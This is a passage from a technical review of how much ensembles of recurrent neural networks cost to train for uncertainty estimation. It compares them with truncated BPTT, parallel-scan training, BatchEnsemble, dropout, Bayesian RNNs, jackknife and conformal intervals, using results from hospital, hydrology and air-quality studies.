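The common shortcut, truncated BPTT, cuts a sequence of 10,000 steps into, say, 100 pieces of 100 steps. The hidden state carries over between pieces, but the gradient stops at each boundary. Memory use falls by a factor of 100. A pass through the data takes about as much computation as before because it still covers every step. However, the network can update its parameters 100 times per pass instead of once.

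Truncation biases the gradient. In the example above, a cut between the second and third steps gives −0.375 instead of −0.5, which still has the right sign. Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, constructed an example where truncation can give the wrong sign. One parameter has a positive effect on the output at first and a larger negative effect later, with the full effect appearing within 23 steps. Truncated BPTT diverged with pieces of 10 steps and even 100, and converged only with pieces of 200. The problem was much milder for an LSTM that predicted English text one letter at a time. Pieces of 50 steps gave a test error of 1.43 bits per letter, against 1.40 for their unbiased method, which varies the length of the pieces at random and reweights the gradient to compensate.

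*Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) shows that if gradients decay geometrically beyond the network's memory, the bias from truncation also decays geometrically as the truncation length grows. For example, a gradient that shrinks by 10% per step falls to 0.5% of its original size after 50 steps.

All members of an ensemble can share this bias. If every member trains on week-long pieces, no gradient connects this winter's demand to last winter's. The hidden state may still carry some information that far, but it isn't trained to do so. The members could then agree closely on a forecast that doesn't account for the season, and their spread wouldn't reveal the omission.

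Checkpointing saves memory without biasing the gradient. For 10,000 steps, one scheme stores only the hidden states at 100 evenly spaced points. During the backward pass, it recomputes the states between neighbouring points as needed, then discards them. This reduces the 2.4 GB in the example to about 32 MB. The recomputation adds one forward pass, which increases training time by a third if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. Gruslys and colleagues choose which states to store to minimise recomputation for a given amount of memory. They calculate that this saves 95% of the memory at 1,000 steps, also for a third more time. Memory is therefore a weak reason to call long sequences infeasible, and time is a stronger one.

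### Two cost laws

Suppose a dataset has n = 1,000 sequences of T = 10,000 steps. Training uses batches of 100 sequences and makes 20 passes (epochs) through the data, for a total of 200 updates. Each update takes 10,000 steps forward and 10,000 steps back. If each step takes 20 microseconds on average, an update takes 0.4 seconds and the whole run takes 80 seconds.

With everything except T fixed, one run takes time aT, where a is a constant (0.008 seconds in this example). An ensemble of M members takes

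$$C_{\text{ensemble}} = M\,aT.$$

The exact blockwise jackknife with interval blocks of length K needs about T/K runs, so it takes

$$C_{\text{interval}} \approx \frac{T}{K}\,aT = \frac{aT^2}{K}.$$

Deleting every combination of sequence and interval multiplies this by n. The next table uses K = 100 and assumes one machine trains the networks one after another. The last column is for a model that takes a day to train instead of 80 seconds.

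| Procedure | Training runs | Total at 80 seconds per run | Total at one day per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 80 seconds | 1 day |
| Ensemble of 5 | 5 | 7 minutes | 5 days |
| Jackknife, interval blocks only | 100 | 2.2 hours | 100 days |
| Jackknife, whole sequences only | 1,000 | 22 hours | 2.7 years |
| Jackknife, both kinds nested | 100,000 | 93 days | 274 years |

Doubling the sequences to 20,000 steps doubles the ensemble's training time to 13 minutes. It quadruples the time for the interval jackknife, to 8.9 hours, and for the nested version, to just over a year. Both jackknife times grow with the square of the sequence length T because the block length K stays fixed. The number of runs would not change if the blocks grew in proportion to T, or if each run deleted a whole sequence instead of a block. But the coverage theorem of Alaa and van der Schaar ties K to how quickly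 the process's dependence on its past decays, and recording the process for longer doesn't change that rate.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed 20 microseconds and 20 epochs, but the ratios between procedures don't. An ensemble takes less time than the interval jackknife whenever M is smaller than T/K. Here T/K is 100, so the ensemble of five takes a twentieth of the time. "Infeasible for long series" is therefore a fair description of exact nested deletion on almost any dataset, but it is fair for a small ensemble only if a single run already strains the compute budget. Tuning alone often takes more runs than an ensemble does. For example, trying three learning rates with three strengths of weight decay takes nine runs.

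### Two hundred LSTMs on hospital records

Dusenberry and colleagues trained the largest recurrent ensemble discussed here to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. It had 200 networks, each with one LSTM layer of 1,024 units and a total of 6.16 million parameters, so the whole ensemble had 1.2 billion. They trained it on NVIDIA V100 GPUs. The data came from 46,520 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, split 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets.

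The overall scores of the 200 networks were so similar that they gave little reason to choose one network over another. The average AUROC on the test set, which here is the probability that a patient who died received a higher predicted risk than one who survived, was 0.862 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The NLL averaged 0.209 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the calibration error was also small, averaging 0.016.

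The choice of network mattered much more for individual patients. The predicted risk of death for the same person differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points between networks. Dusenberry and colleagues set each network's alarm threshold to catch 70% of deaths. Nearly all the networks then gave the same decision for some patients, but their decisions were split for others. Networks that did better on male patients also tended to do worse on female patients, with a correlation of −0.44. A hospital that trained only one network would not learn which group it performed better on because of its random seed.

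They compared the ensemble with five Bayesian networks that differ in which parameters have a probability distribution. They trained each Bayesian network once and drew 200 samples from it at prediction time. They repeated the comparison on eICU, a larger collection of intensive-care records from across the United States. The table gives test scores for predicting death.

| Method | MIMIC-III AUROC | MIMIC-III NLL | eICU AUROC | eICU NLL |
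|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 200 | 0.864 | 0.205 | 0.787 | 0.244 |
| Bayesian embeddings | 0.861 | 0.206 | 0.773 | 0.162 |
| Bayesian output layer | 0.857 | 0.225 | 0.758 | 0.181 |
| Bayesian hidden and output layers | 0.861 | 0.210 | 0.782 | 0.171 |
| Bayesian LSTM, hidden and output layers | 0.854 | 0.215 | 0.781 | 0.158 |
| Fully Bayesian | 0.855 | 0.210 | 0.782 | 0.154 |

Dusenberry and colleagues write that all the Bayesian networks matched or beat the ensemble on NLL. In their MIMIC-III results, however, the ensemble has the lowest NLL, though it leads Bayesian embeddings by less than 0.001. On eICU the ensemble has by far the worst NLL but the best AUROC, which is an odd combination. Its NLL rises by exactly 0.1000 from validation to test, while the Bayesian networks' NLLs rise by 0.009 to 0.017. A wrong digit in the table could explain this, and without that NLL the eICU results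 would not show the ensemble doing clearly worse.

The argument for Bayesian embeddings is that they reduce training compute. The network that uses them has 7.22 million parameters and needs one training run instead of 200. For the four patients whose predictions were plotted, its spread looked much like the ensemble's. But the comparison with 200 networks favors Bayesian embeddings, since an ensemble of five would need only a fortieth of the ensemble's training compute. No results were reported for an ensemble of that size. Averaging all 200 networks lowered the NLL only from 0.209 to 0.205, so the extra members did little for the overall scores. They were useful for showing which patients' predictions depended on the seed.

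Because each time step covered a whole day, the sequences were short unless the stay was long, so the experiment doesn't test long series.

### A year of rain and a year of hours

Hydrologists train LSTMs on longer sequences because predicting tomorrow's river flow requires months of weather data. Snow that fell in December, for example, may reach the river in May. In *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) used 270 days of weather data for each prediction, across 531 river basins in the United States. They trained eight LSTMs from different random seeds and combined them. *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS* (2019) also averaged eight LSTMs, with inputs of up to 365 days, to reduce errors from random initialisation. Hydrologists were already routinely using ensembles larger than the recommended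 five a year before Alaa and van der Schaar called large ensembles infeasible.

Other hydrologists train many networks without using them as an ensemble. *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021) trained one river model 100 times, with 365 days of input. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2026) trained 40 networks for each river basin, using ten seeds at each of four input lengths between 300 and 390 days, and kept only the network with the best validation score. Keeping ten of the 40 would have provided a spread of predictions without further training.

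Training on hourly data takes far more computation than training on daily data. Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2020), in *Rainfall–Runoff Prediction at Multiple Timescales with a Single Long Short-Term Memory Network*, trained an LSTM on windows of 180 days, or 4,320 hours. Each window is about 12 times as long as a year of daily readings, and hourly data supply 24 times as many windows, so one pass through the data takes about 280 times as many time steps. A single run took more than a day on one V100. Gauch and colleagues say this kept them from searching more widely for good settings.

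An ensemble of five such networks would take more than five days to train on one GPU, and an ensemble of 200 would take more than six months. At this scale, Alaa and van der Schaar's claim about large ensembles and long series holds for a group with one or two GPUs. But anyone who could borrow five GPUs for a day or two could train five members.

Gauch and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the training time. A river smooths out its inputs, so the exact hour at which rain fell four months ago hardly matters, and their multi-timescale LSTMs process the distant past in daily steps and only recent days in hourly ones. A version with 365 daily and 72 hourly steps processes 437 steps instead of 4,320 and covers a longer period. Training took about six hours for one design and eight for another, with no loss of accuracy, so a five-member ensemble would take 30 to 40 hours.

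A second study of hourly river flow suggests that training a model several times matters more when inputs are long. *Multi-Time-Scale Input Approaches for Hourly-Scale Rainfall-Runoff Modeling based on Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) trained each of its designs 100 times and scored them by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the river's average flow. For the ordinary LSTM, the best run beat the median run by 0.36 on validation data, so a single run could have produced a far worse model than the design allows. The runs hardly differed for a design that takes in different timescales separately.

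### A long series cut into short windows

A network can sometimes be trained on short sequences even when the record is long. *Comparison of Uncertainty Quantification with Deep Learning in Time Series Regression* (Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) used five years of hourly air-quality readings from Beijing, 43,825 in all, and gave the network only the last 12 hours for each prediction. With windows of fixed length, the total computation grows in proportion to the length of the record, but no chain of steps is longer than 12, and a GPU can process many windows at once. The network can't learn effects that take more than 12 hours to appear, so such short windows suit air quality better than snowmelt.

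The study is also one of the few to compare a recurrent ensemble with other uncertainty methods on forecasting. The table gives the NLL of small LSTMs on the Beijing data and on German air-pressure data. DropConnect switches off random connections instead of random units. Flipout and Bayes by Backprop are variational methods.

| LSTM method | NLL, Beijing air quality | NLL, air pressure |
|---|---|---|
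| One network with variance output | 8.04 | 6.70 |
| Ensemble | 1.61 | 1.56 |
| MC dropout | 8.59 | 10.51 |
| DropConnect | 4.33 | 4.04 |
| Flipout | 13.85 | 96.60 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 102.71 | 196.70 |

The ensemble won by a wide margin and had the lowest squared error on both datasets. However, the competing methods were weaker than their names suggest, because they kept ordinary LSTM layers and used Bayesian or dropout versions only for the remaining layers. Forecasts further into the future should be less certain, but Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro rated the LSTM ensemble "bad" on how its scores changed as the forecast extended from one hour to twelve.

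### Linear recurrences

Since 2020, researchers have found ways to avoid processing the steps one at a time. The simplest applies when the new state is a linear function of the old one:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t .$$

Substituting one step into the next gives h₂ = A₂A₁h₀ + (A₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form as a single step. A processor can therefore merge steps 1 and 2 at the same time as steps 3 and 4, and so on along the sequence, then merge the results in pairs. This procedure, a parallel scan, needs 15 rounds for a sequence of 32,768 steps. State-space models such as Mamba use it for training.

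Restricting networks to linear recurrences can make them worse at some tasks. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested whether single-layer networks could tell if a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Mamba2, which uses a linear recurrence, was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, while nonlinear recurrent networks got every string right. The restriction did not visibly hurt performance on ordinary text. Among language models with about seven billion parameters, Mamba2 had the lowest perplexity (the exponential of the NLL per token), at 8.62, compared with 9.16 for their version of the LSTM and 9.55 for a transformer. Linear recurrences also did badly in *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Hess, Götz and Durstewitz, 2026), which tested whether models could reproduce the long-run behaviour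 of chaotic systems, including ones they had observed only in part.

### Solving for every state at once

Nonlinear networks need another method. One can guess all the states of the sequence together, then correct the guesses until each state follows from the one before it. If h_t is the current guess and g the network's update, Newton's method computes the corrections Δ_t from

$$\Delta_t = J_t\,\Delta_{t-1} + \big(g(h_{t-1}, x_t) - h_t\big),$$

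where J_t is the slope of g with respect to the previous state. The term in brackets is the amount by which the guess at step t fails to follow from the guess at step t − 1. This is a linear recurrence in Δ, so a parallel scan can solve it.

For example, let h_t = 1 + h²_{t−1}/4, with h_0 = 0. The true states are 1, 1.25 and 1.391. If all three guesses are 1, the mismatches are 0, 0.25 and 0.25, and the slope at a state of 1 is 0.5. The corrections are then 0, 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.375, which makes the new guesses 1, 1.25 and 1.375. A second round gives the exact states. The backward pass of BPTT is already linear, so it needs only one scan.

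Danieli and colleagues measured speedups of up to 665 times over processing the steps in order, and three rounds of corrections were always enough. They achieved this by altering the LSTM so that each unit's recurrence depends only on its own past, and later layers mix the units. In an ordinary LSTM, each unit's update depends on the previous outputs of all the units, so J is a full matrix. Merging two steps of a network with a state of 100 numbers then takes about a million multiplications, while advancing it one step takes about 10,000. For someone who wants an ensemble of standard LSTMs, the altered design is a useful substitute only if it forecasts as well.

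Hess and colleagues kept the full matrices but used very small states. On a sequence of 32,768 steps with a state of four numbers, training ran up to 870 times as fast as the sequential method. Fully training a slightly larger network took about ten minutes on one GPU, compared with an estimated 34 hours sequentially. They also used the method on sequences of 50,000 steps from recordings of living neurons. When the data contained slow patterns, longer sequences gave better models even with the total amount of data per update held fixed, so they can be worth the added training time.

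The corrections converge quickly only if small changes in a state die away. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, concludes that for such predictable models the number of consecutive operations grows as (log T)² instead of T. In a chaotic system small changes grow, and the method may need nearly T rounds, which is slower than going step by step. Hess and colleagues handle chaos by pulling the states partway towards the observed data during training. When they tried to save computation by ignoring the connections between units in J, convergence took about 100 times as many rounds, and 14 of 20 runs broke down on a partially observed system.

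Other work treats the problem as only partly solved. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) objects that the solvers rely on convergence assumptions and simplified matrices, and proposes combining states in a hierarchy that is parallel by construction. According to *ParaTTT* (2026), some new nonlinear networks still process the sequence one step at a time in both the forward and backward passes.

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as one network however fast each run is, but that matters less when runs are short. With the run times that Hess and colleagues report, training five members would take 50 minutes instead of a week. Shorter runs also make the exact jackknife more practical. Refitting after deleting each block of 100 steps from a sequence of 32,768 takes 327 runs, or about 55 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 463 days at 34 hours each. For networks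 this small, exact refitting could replace the influence functions that Alaa and van der Schaar introduced to avoid it.

### Members side by side, or members with a head start

Ensemble members can also share a processor. Because they have the same architecture, software can stack their parameters and compute each step for all of them at once. In the 80-second example, suppose each network is an LSTM with 100 units and five inputs. A forward step for a batch of 100 sequences takes about 8.4 million arithmetic operations. A GPU that performs ten trillion operations per second would finish them in less than a microsecond, so most of the 20 microseconds would go to starting operations and moving data. Five members would need about four microseconds of arithmetic per forward step. They might train in little more time than one network, though they would need five times the memory.

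The time saved by training several ensemble members together on one processor disappears as networks get larger, because one member then keeps the processor busy. Parallel scans use the same spare capacity, so the two gains don't fully add up. Hess and colleagues found that large problems quickly saturated their GPU's memory bandwidth, after which the time per update grew almost in proportion to sequence length. Spreading one sequence over several GPUs restored the speedup, but those GPUs could instead have trained other members.

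Pretrained forecasting models also change how much compute an ensemble needs. Their developers train one large model on many different series, and a user then applies it to a new series with little or no further training. Hess and colleagues note that recurrent networks already serve as the core of such models for dynamical systems. If adapting the model takes an hour, five adapted copies take five hours, however long the original training took. But all five start from the same parameters, so the spread of their forecasts may miss much of the uncertainty, as happened with reward models that shared pretraining. Pretraining five models separately would avoid this but take five times the compute, and few users have enough to pretrain even one.

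## Whether estimates from one training run can replace the ensemble

When one network takes more than a day to train, the obvious way to save time is to train only once. Some methods fit several members into a single network. Others draw random versions of one network at prediction time, estimate the effect of retraining, or build intervals from errors on held-out data. To replace a deep ensemble, a method must match its forecasts and recognise unfamiliar inputs about as well, but few experiments on sequences test both.

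### Members that share weights

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, keep one full weight matrix W per layer and give each member i two short vectors, r_i and s_i. The member's own matrix is

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top),$$

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry, so r_i rescales the rows of W and s_i rescales its columns. If W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), then r = (1, −1) and s = (1, 0.5) give a member with rows (1, 1) and (−3, −2). Training adjusts W using every member's errors, but adjusts each pair of vectors using only that member's errors.

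The recurrent matrix of an LSTM with 100 units has 100 × 400 = 40,000 entries. Ten independent members need 400,000 entries, while ten BatchEnsemble members need 45,000. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a BatchEnsemble of four raised accuracy from 78.3% to 80.3%, and four separate networks reached 81.0%. The BatchEnsemble took 50% more training iterations than one network because each member received only part of every batch.

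For an RNN on long sequences, sharing weights saves much less. In the earlier example of an LSTM trained on 10,000 steps, the stored states took 2.4 GB and the parameters only 0.17 MB. BatchEnsemble members share parameters but not hidden states. If ten members each read the full batch, their states would take 24 GB, the same as for ten independent networks, and sharing would save only about 1.5 MB of parameters. The arithmetic would also be about the same, because each member multiplies its own state by the shared matrix. Splitting the batch among the members avoids the extra memory and arithmetic, but each member's vectors then learn from only a tenth of the data in each pass. Running the members through the sequence together cuts waiting time, but independent networks can also run together if software stacks their parameters.

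### A GRU with ten members inside

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, built a recurrent version called GRUBE. Its hidden state H_t is a table with one row per member. The update gate, which controls how much of the old state to replace, is

$$Z_t = \sigma\big((([X_t, H_{t-1}] \circ R_z)\,W_z)\circ S_z + B_z\big),$$

where the rows of R_z and S_z are the members' scaling vectors, B_z holds their biases, and σ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. The GRU's other two matrices get the same treatment. To forecast several steps ahead, each member draws a value from its predicted Gaussian, takes that value as its next input, and repeats. The variation among 2,000 such paths includes both noise and disagreement between members.

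Blørstad and colleagues compared GRUBE with an ensemble of ten ordinary GRUs on two series, 397 months of US electricity production and 3,650 daily minimum temperatures from Melbourne. The networks took 12 steps as input and forecast the next five. GRUBE had the lowest forecast error and the lowest NLL on both series, though the ensemble's error was only slightly higher. The ensemble was slightly better calibrated on the temperatures. GRUBE has 10,790 parameters, about a fifth of the ensemble's 55,380. Blørstad and colleagues base their efficiency claim on these counts, not on measured training times.

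The test problems are very small. The electricity series has only about 300 training windows, so a GRU with 5,538 parameters can easily overfit. Blørstad and colleagues suggest that sharing parameters acts as a regulariser, which would explain why GRUBE beat ten independent networks. They used the same fixed settings for every method and no weight decay, so tuning might have helped the ensemble more. The windows are also only 12 steps long, so the experiment doesn't test long sequences.

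Tests on tabular data show that methods with similar scores can differ in how much their members disagree. On California house prices, a deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble had nearly the same error under distribution shift, but the variance between members rose from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble and only to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble. The larger rise is easier to detect, but the larger variance isn't necessarily better, because the average squared error was only about 0.03.

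### Near-identical members

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* that BatchEnsemble is close to being a single model. They trained 18-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on ordinary images, strongly corrupted images, and photographs of house numbers. Disagreement in the table is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

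| Method | NLL, ordinary | NLL, corrupted | Disagreement, ordinary | Disagreement, house numbers | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.237 | 2.545 | none | none | 0.893 |
| MC dropout | 0.210 | 2.054 | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.230 | 2.357 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.152 | 1.682 | 0.037 | 0.277 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble achieved 8% of the deep ensemble's improvement in NLL on ordinary images, and its members' predictions hardly differed, even on images of house numbers. In a separate test on handwritten digits, four members of a simple feed-forward network had nearly identical weights and predictions.

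Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that the weights BatchEnsemble can reach are a vanishingly small part of those independent networks can reach. In the two-by-two example, the product of W's diagonal entries divided by the product of the other two is 2/3, and rescaling rows and columns never changes that ratio. No member can therefore have four equal entries, which would make the ratio 1. But this proof alone doesn't show that the members must agree, because a vanishingly small set of weights can still contain very different ones, just as a curve has no area but can pass through distant parts of a plane.

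Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the conflict with Wen and colleagues' results to scale, because the earlier study used wider, deeper networks and trained them for up to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights across an image, are responsible, but concede that this can't explain the result on digits, where the network had no such layers.

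Two other studies count against both explanations. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) tested BatchEnsemble as a baseline in large networks. On CIFAR-10, it achieved 36% of a full ensemble's improvement in NLL. On ImageNet, its NLL was slightly worse than a single network's (0.951 against 0.943), so scale isn't enough. Thuy and Benoit's *Reliable uncertainty with cheaper neural network ensembles* (2024) used a small convolutional network to recognise industrial parts, and BatchEnsemble beat an ensemble of ten, with an NLL of 0.050 against 0.070. It was also at least as uncertain about unfamiliar parts. Training took 1.5 times as long as for a single network, compared with ten times for the ensemble.

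The amount of training data may explain more. Wen and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members were about as diverse as independent networks when data were scarce. They attribute this to training moving the parameters only a little, which leaves the members as different as their random starting vectors made them. This explanation fits the good results on 300 windows of electricity data and the poor ones on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. It doesn't explain why two studies of CIFAR-10 disagree, which is more likely due to the length of training. If Wen and colleagues are right, BatchEnsemble should suit short series and small hospital datasets, but its members should become more alike on long series with plenty of data, where avoiding repeated training would save the most.

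### Snapshots from one run

A snapshot ensemble trains one network with a learning rate that repeatedly falls and jumps back up. Each time the rate falls, the network settles near a minimum, and a copy of its parameters becomes a member of the ensemble. The jump then pushes the network towards another minimum. This saves training time, which accounts for most of the computation for an RNN on long sequences, but ten members still need ten times the memory of one network and ten passes for each prediction.

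In Thuy and Benoit's test, the snapshot ensemble had an NLL of 0.177, worse than the single network's 0.112. Training made 200 passes through the data for ten snapshots, so each had only about 20. The snapshots were diverse early in training, when they were inaccurate, but similar by the time they were accurate. Longer cycles would give better members, but fewer of them for the same amount of training.

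### One mask per sequence

Monte Carlo dropout has to be modified to work inside a recurrent network. If dropout switches off a different random set of units at every step, the network loses the information it has stored. For example, if a single unit carries a piece of information and dropout erases it with probability 0.25 per step, the chance that it survives 20 steps is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Researchers therefore used to apply dropout only to an RNN's inputs and outputs, not to its recurrent connections.

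Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, draw one random dropout mask per sequence and use it at every step, so each unit is either kept or dropped for the whole sequence. They derive this rule from variational inference by treating each mask as a draw of the network's weights. An RNN uses the same weights at every step, so one draw has to apply to the whole sequence. Repeating the forecast with a new mask each time gives a spread of predictions.

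Their results on English newspaper text, measured in perplexity (lower is better), allow a comparison with ensembling. A large LSTM trained with this dropout scored 75.2 with a single prediction pass, and averaging 1,000 passes with different masks lowered this to 73.4. Averaging ten separately trained LSTMs of this kind lowered it to 68.7. The 1,000 masks reduced NLL by 0.024 per word, and the extra training runs reduced it by a further 0.066. An earlier group had needed 38 LSTMs to reach 68.7, so recurrent ensembles much larger than five already existed by 2015.

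Gal and Ghahramani measured accuracy and left uncertainty for future work. Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro measured uncertainty for a closely related method, DropConnect, in their forecasts of Beijing's air quality. DropConnect matched the ensemble's calibration error of 0.17 and nearly matched its squared error (0.36 against 0.34), but its NLL was much worse. They randomised only the layers after the LSTM, so we can infer little about random recurrent weights from their result.

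### Distributions over recurrent weights

A Bayesian RNN replaces each weight with a distribution, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation, which doubles the number of parameters. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals, 2017) draws the weights once per batch and keeps them for all the time steps, much as Gal and Ghahramani keep a dropout mask. The paper also proposes "posterior sharpening", which uses gradients from the data to adjust the weight distribution and so reduce its variance.

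Bayesian neural networks usually treat all weights as independent. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) instead writes each weight matrix as W = ABᵀ, where A and B have only r columns, and puts the distributions on A and B. Weights that depend on the same entries of A or B then vary together. With r = 15, the 100 × 400 matrix of the LSTM above needs 15,000 parameters, compared with 80,000 for independent Gaussians and 200,000 for an ensemble of five.

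Toure and Stephens tested the method on several kinds of network, including LSTMs. It used up to 33 times fewer parameters than five-member ensembles and detected unfamiliar inputs better than Bayesian networks with independent weights. They report that ensembles can still have better likelihoods on familiar data. The method's distribution also covers a vanishingly small part of the possible weights, which is another reason not to infer too much from Zamyatin and colleagues' proof.

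The restriction has a price, which they bound. If σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of the best full matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, then replacing it with its best approximation of rank r raises the expected loss by at most

$$L R \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2},$$

where L limits how steeply the loss can change and R limits the size of the inputs. The bound is for one matrix applied once. An LSTM applies its recurrent matrix at every step, so a small error can build up over a long sequence in ways the bound doesn't cover.

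*Rank-1 Factors* combines random weights with BatchEnsemble by putting distributions only on the scaling vectors. On ImageNet, this achieved 86% of a full ensemble's improvement in NLL with less than 2% more parameters than a single network. On corrupted images, its NLL was slightly better than the ensemble's (2.95 against 2.98). This is some of the best evidence that one training run can come close to an ensemble, though it comes from photographs. The paper also tests LSTMs with random scaling vectors against deep ensembles, using the same hospital records on which Dusenberry and colleagues' Bayesian embeddings nearly matched 200 LSTMs.

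### Estimating what retraining would do

The blockwise jackknife of Alaa and van der Schaar also needs only one training run if influence functions can replace the refitted networks. An influence function describes a small move away from the current minimum of the loss. Retraining a deep network from a new random start can end in a different minimum, so even a perfect influence function does not capture the variation that a deep ensemble measures.

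Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that influence-function estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Bae and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the estimates often match retraining poorly in nonlinear networks. They argue that influence functions instead approximate the result of adjusting the trained network to the removal of a training example while keeping its parameters and predictions close to what they were. That can be useful for tracing a prediction back to particular examples, but the jackknife's coverage guarantee requires actual refitting.

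Stankevičiūtė and colleagues tested the blockwise jackknife on simulated series of 15 steps, forecasting the next five. They aimed for intervals that would contain all five values 90% of the time. When the noise variance was constant within each series, the jackknife's intervals contained all five values every time. Their average widths were 98, 33, 36, 34 and 51 at noise variances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, while the average widths from the team's own method stayed between 16 and 18. Poor estimates of the refitted networks could cause such swings in the jackknife's widths, but so could chance, since each figure comes from a single run.

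### Intervals from held-out errors

Their own method, conformal forecasting, doesn't try to measure how networks vary. It sets aside m sequences for calibration, trains one RNN on the rest, and records the size of its errors on the held-out sequences at each of the H future steps. The interval at step h extends either side of the forecast by

$$\hat\varepsilon_h = \text{the } \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha/H)\rceil\text{-th smallest error at step } h.$$

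Dividing the error rate α by H makes the guarantee hold for all the steps together. With m = 1,000, H = 5 and α = 0.1, the margin is the 981st smallest error, so each step gets about 98% coverage and all five together get at least 90%. The only extra computation is one pass over the calibration set. Calibration also leaves less data for training, and in the simulations it used half of the 2,000 sequences.

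The guarantee requires the sequences to be exchangeable. Records of unrelated patients from the same hospital meet this condition, but hours within one record of electricity demand don't. The method assumes nothing about dependence within each sequence, so it avoids the problem with mixing times that affects the blockwise jackknife.

Stankevičiūtė and colleagues also compared their method with a quantile network and recurrent dropout on real data. Coverage in the table is the share of sequences for which every future step fell inside its interval, and the target is 90%.

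| Dataset | Steps ahead | Dropout | Quantile network | Conformal | Average conformal interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell counts | 2 | 40.2% | 89.3% | 94.0% | 20.6 |
| Brain-wave recordings | 10 | 3.3% | 48.0% | 96.5% | 61.9 |
| Covid-19 cases by UK district | 50 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 89.7% | 734 |

Some of the conformal intervals' lead comes from dividing α by H. Without that step, their coverage fell to 59.4% on the brain-wave data and 55.5% on the Covid-19 case data. The intervals for white blood cell counts are also more than three times as wide as the normal range of 4 to 10.

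The formula can't be used on the Covid-19 data because, with 100 calibration districts and 50 future steps, it requires the 101st smallest of 100 errors. A valid interval would have to be infinitely wide, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the result of 89.7%. The method needs at least H/α − 1 calibration sequences, which is 499 here.

### Correct coverage and unfamiliar inputs

A conformal margin ε̂_h is the same for every patient, so the intervals can reach 90% coverage overall while containing the true value far less often for unusual patients. A doctor cannot tell from the interval widths which patients those are.

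Conformal prediction can address this by using an ensemble. It divides each held-out error by the ensemble's predicted standard deviation, takes the appropriate quantile q of those ratios, and gives each new case the interval μ_*(x) ± qσ_*(x). If q is 1.5, a patient with a predicted standard deviation of 2 gets a margin of 3, and one with a predicted standard deviation of 6 gets a margin of 9. The coverage guarantee is the same as before, but the widths now depend on the patient. Conformal prediction therefore complements a deep ensemble more than it replaces one.

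Distribution shift breaks the coverage guarantee for both fixed-margin and ensemble-based intervals. If a network's errors are normally distributed and twice as large at a second hospital, 90% intervals calibrated at the first hospital contain the true value only 59% of the time at the second. Fixed margins stay the same width, so they don't reflect the larger errors. An ensemble's intervals may widen, but only to the extent that its members' predictions for the new patients differ.

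EnbPI, which Chen Xu and Yao Xie introduced in 2021, produces prediction intervals for a single time series. It trains a bootstrap ensemble once. For each past time step, it averages the predictions of the members whose resamples left that step out, and records the error of that average. Quantiles of recent errors set the width of the next interval. As new observations arrive, their errors replace the oldest ones, so the intervals can adapt without retraining.

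EnbPI does not assume exchangeability, but it needs other assumptions, chiefly that the errors behave similarly over time and that the dependence between them fades as they get further apart. Its coverage is only approximate. After a sudden change, the intervals widen only once the forecasts have been wrong for a while. That delay may be acceptable for hourly electricity demand but not for a patient's first day in intensive care.

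EnbPI also requires training an ensemble. A bootstrap resample leaves out any given step with probability 0.37, so with five members, about 10% of the steps appear in every member's resample. With 20 members, about 0.01% do. EnbPI avoids retraining as data arrive, but it may initially need more networks than the five in the 2017 recipe.

### A simulated flow

*Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, 2026) appears to show an ensemble of recurrent networks performing much worse than other methods. The paper studies a network that replaces part of a fluid simulation. An autoencoder compresses the fluid's velocities into a short code and expands it again, and an RNN predicts the next code from earlier ones. Each test run covers 1,000 time steps, far more than in most of the tests above.

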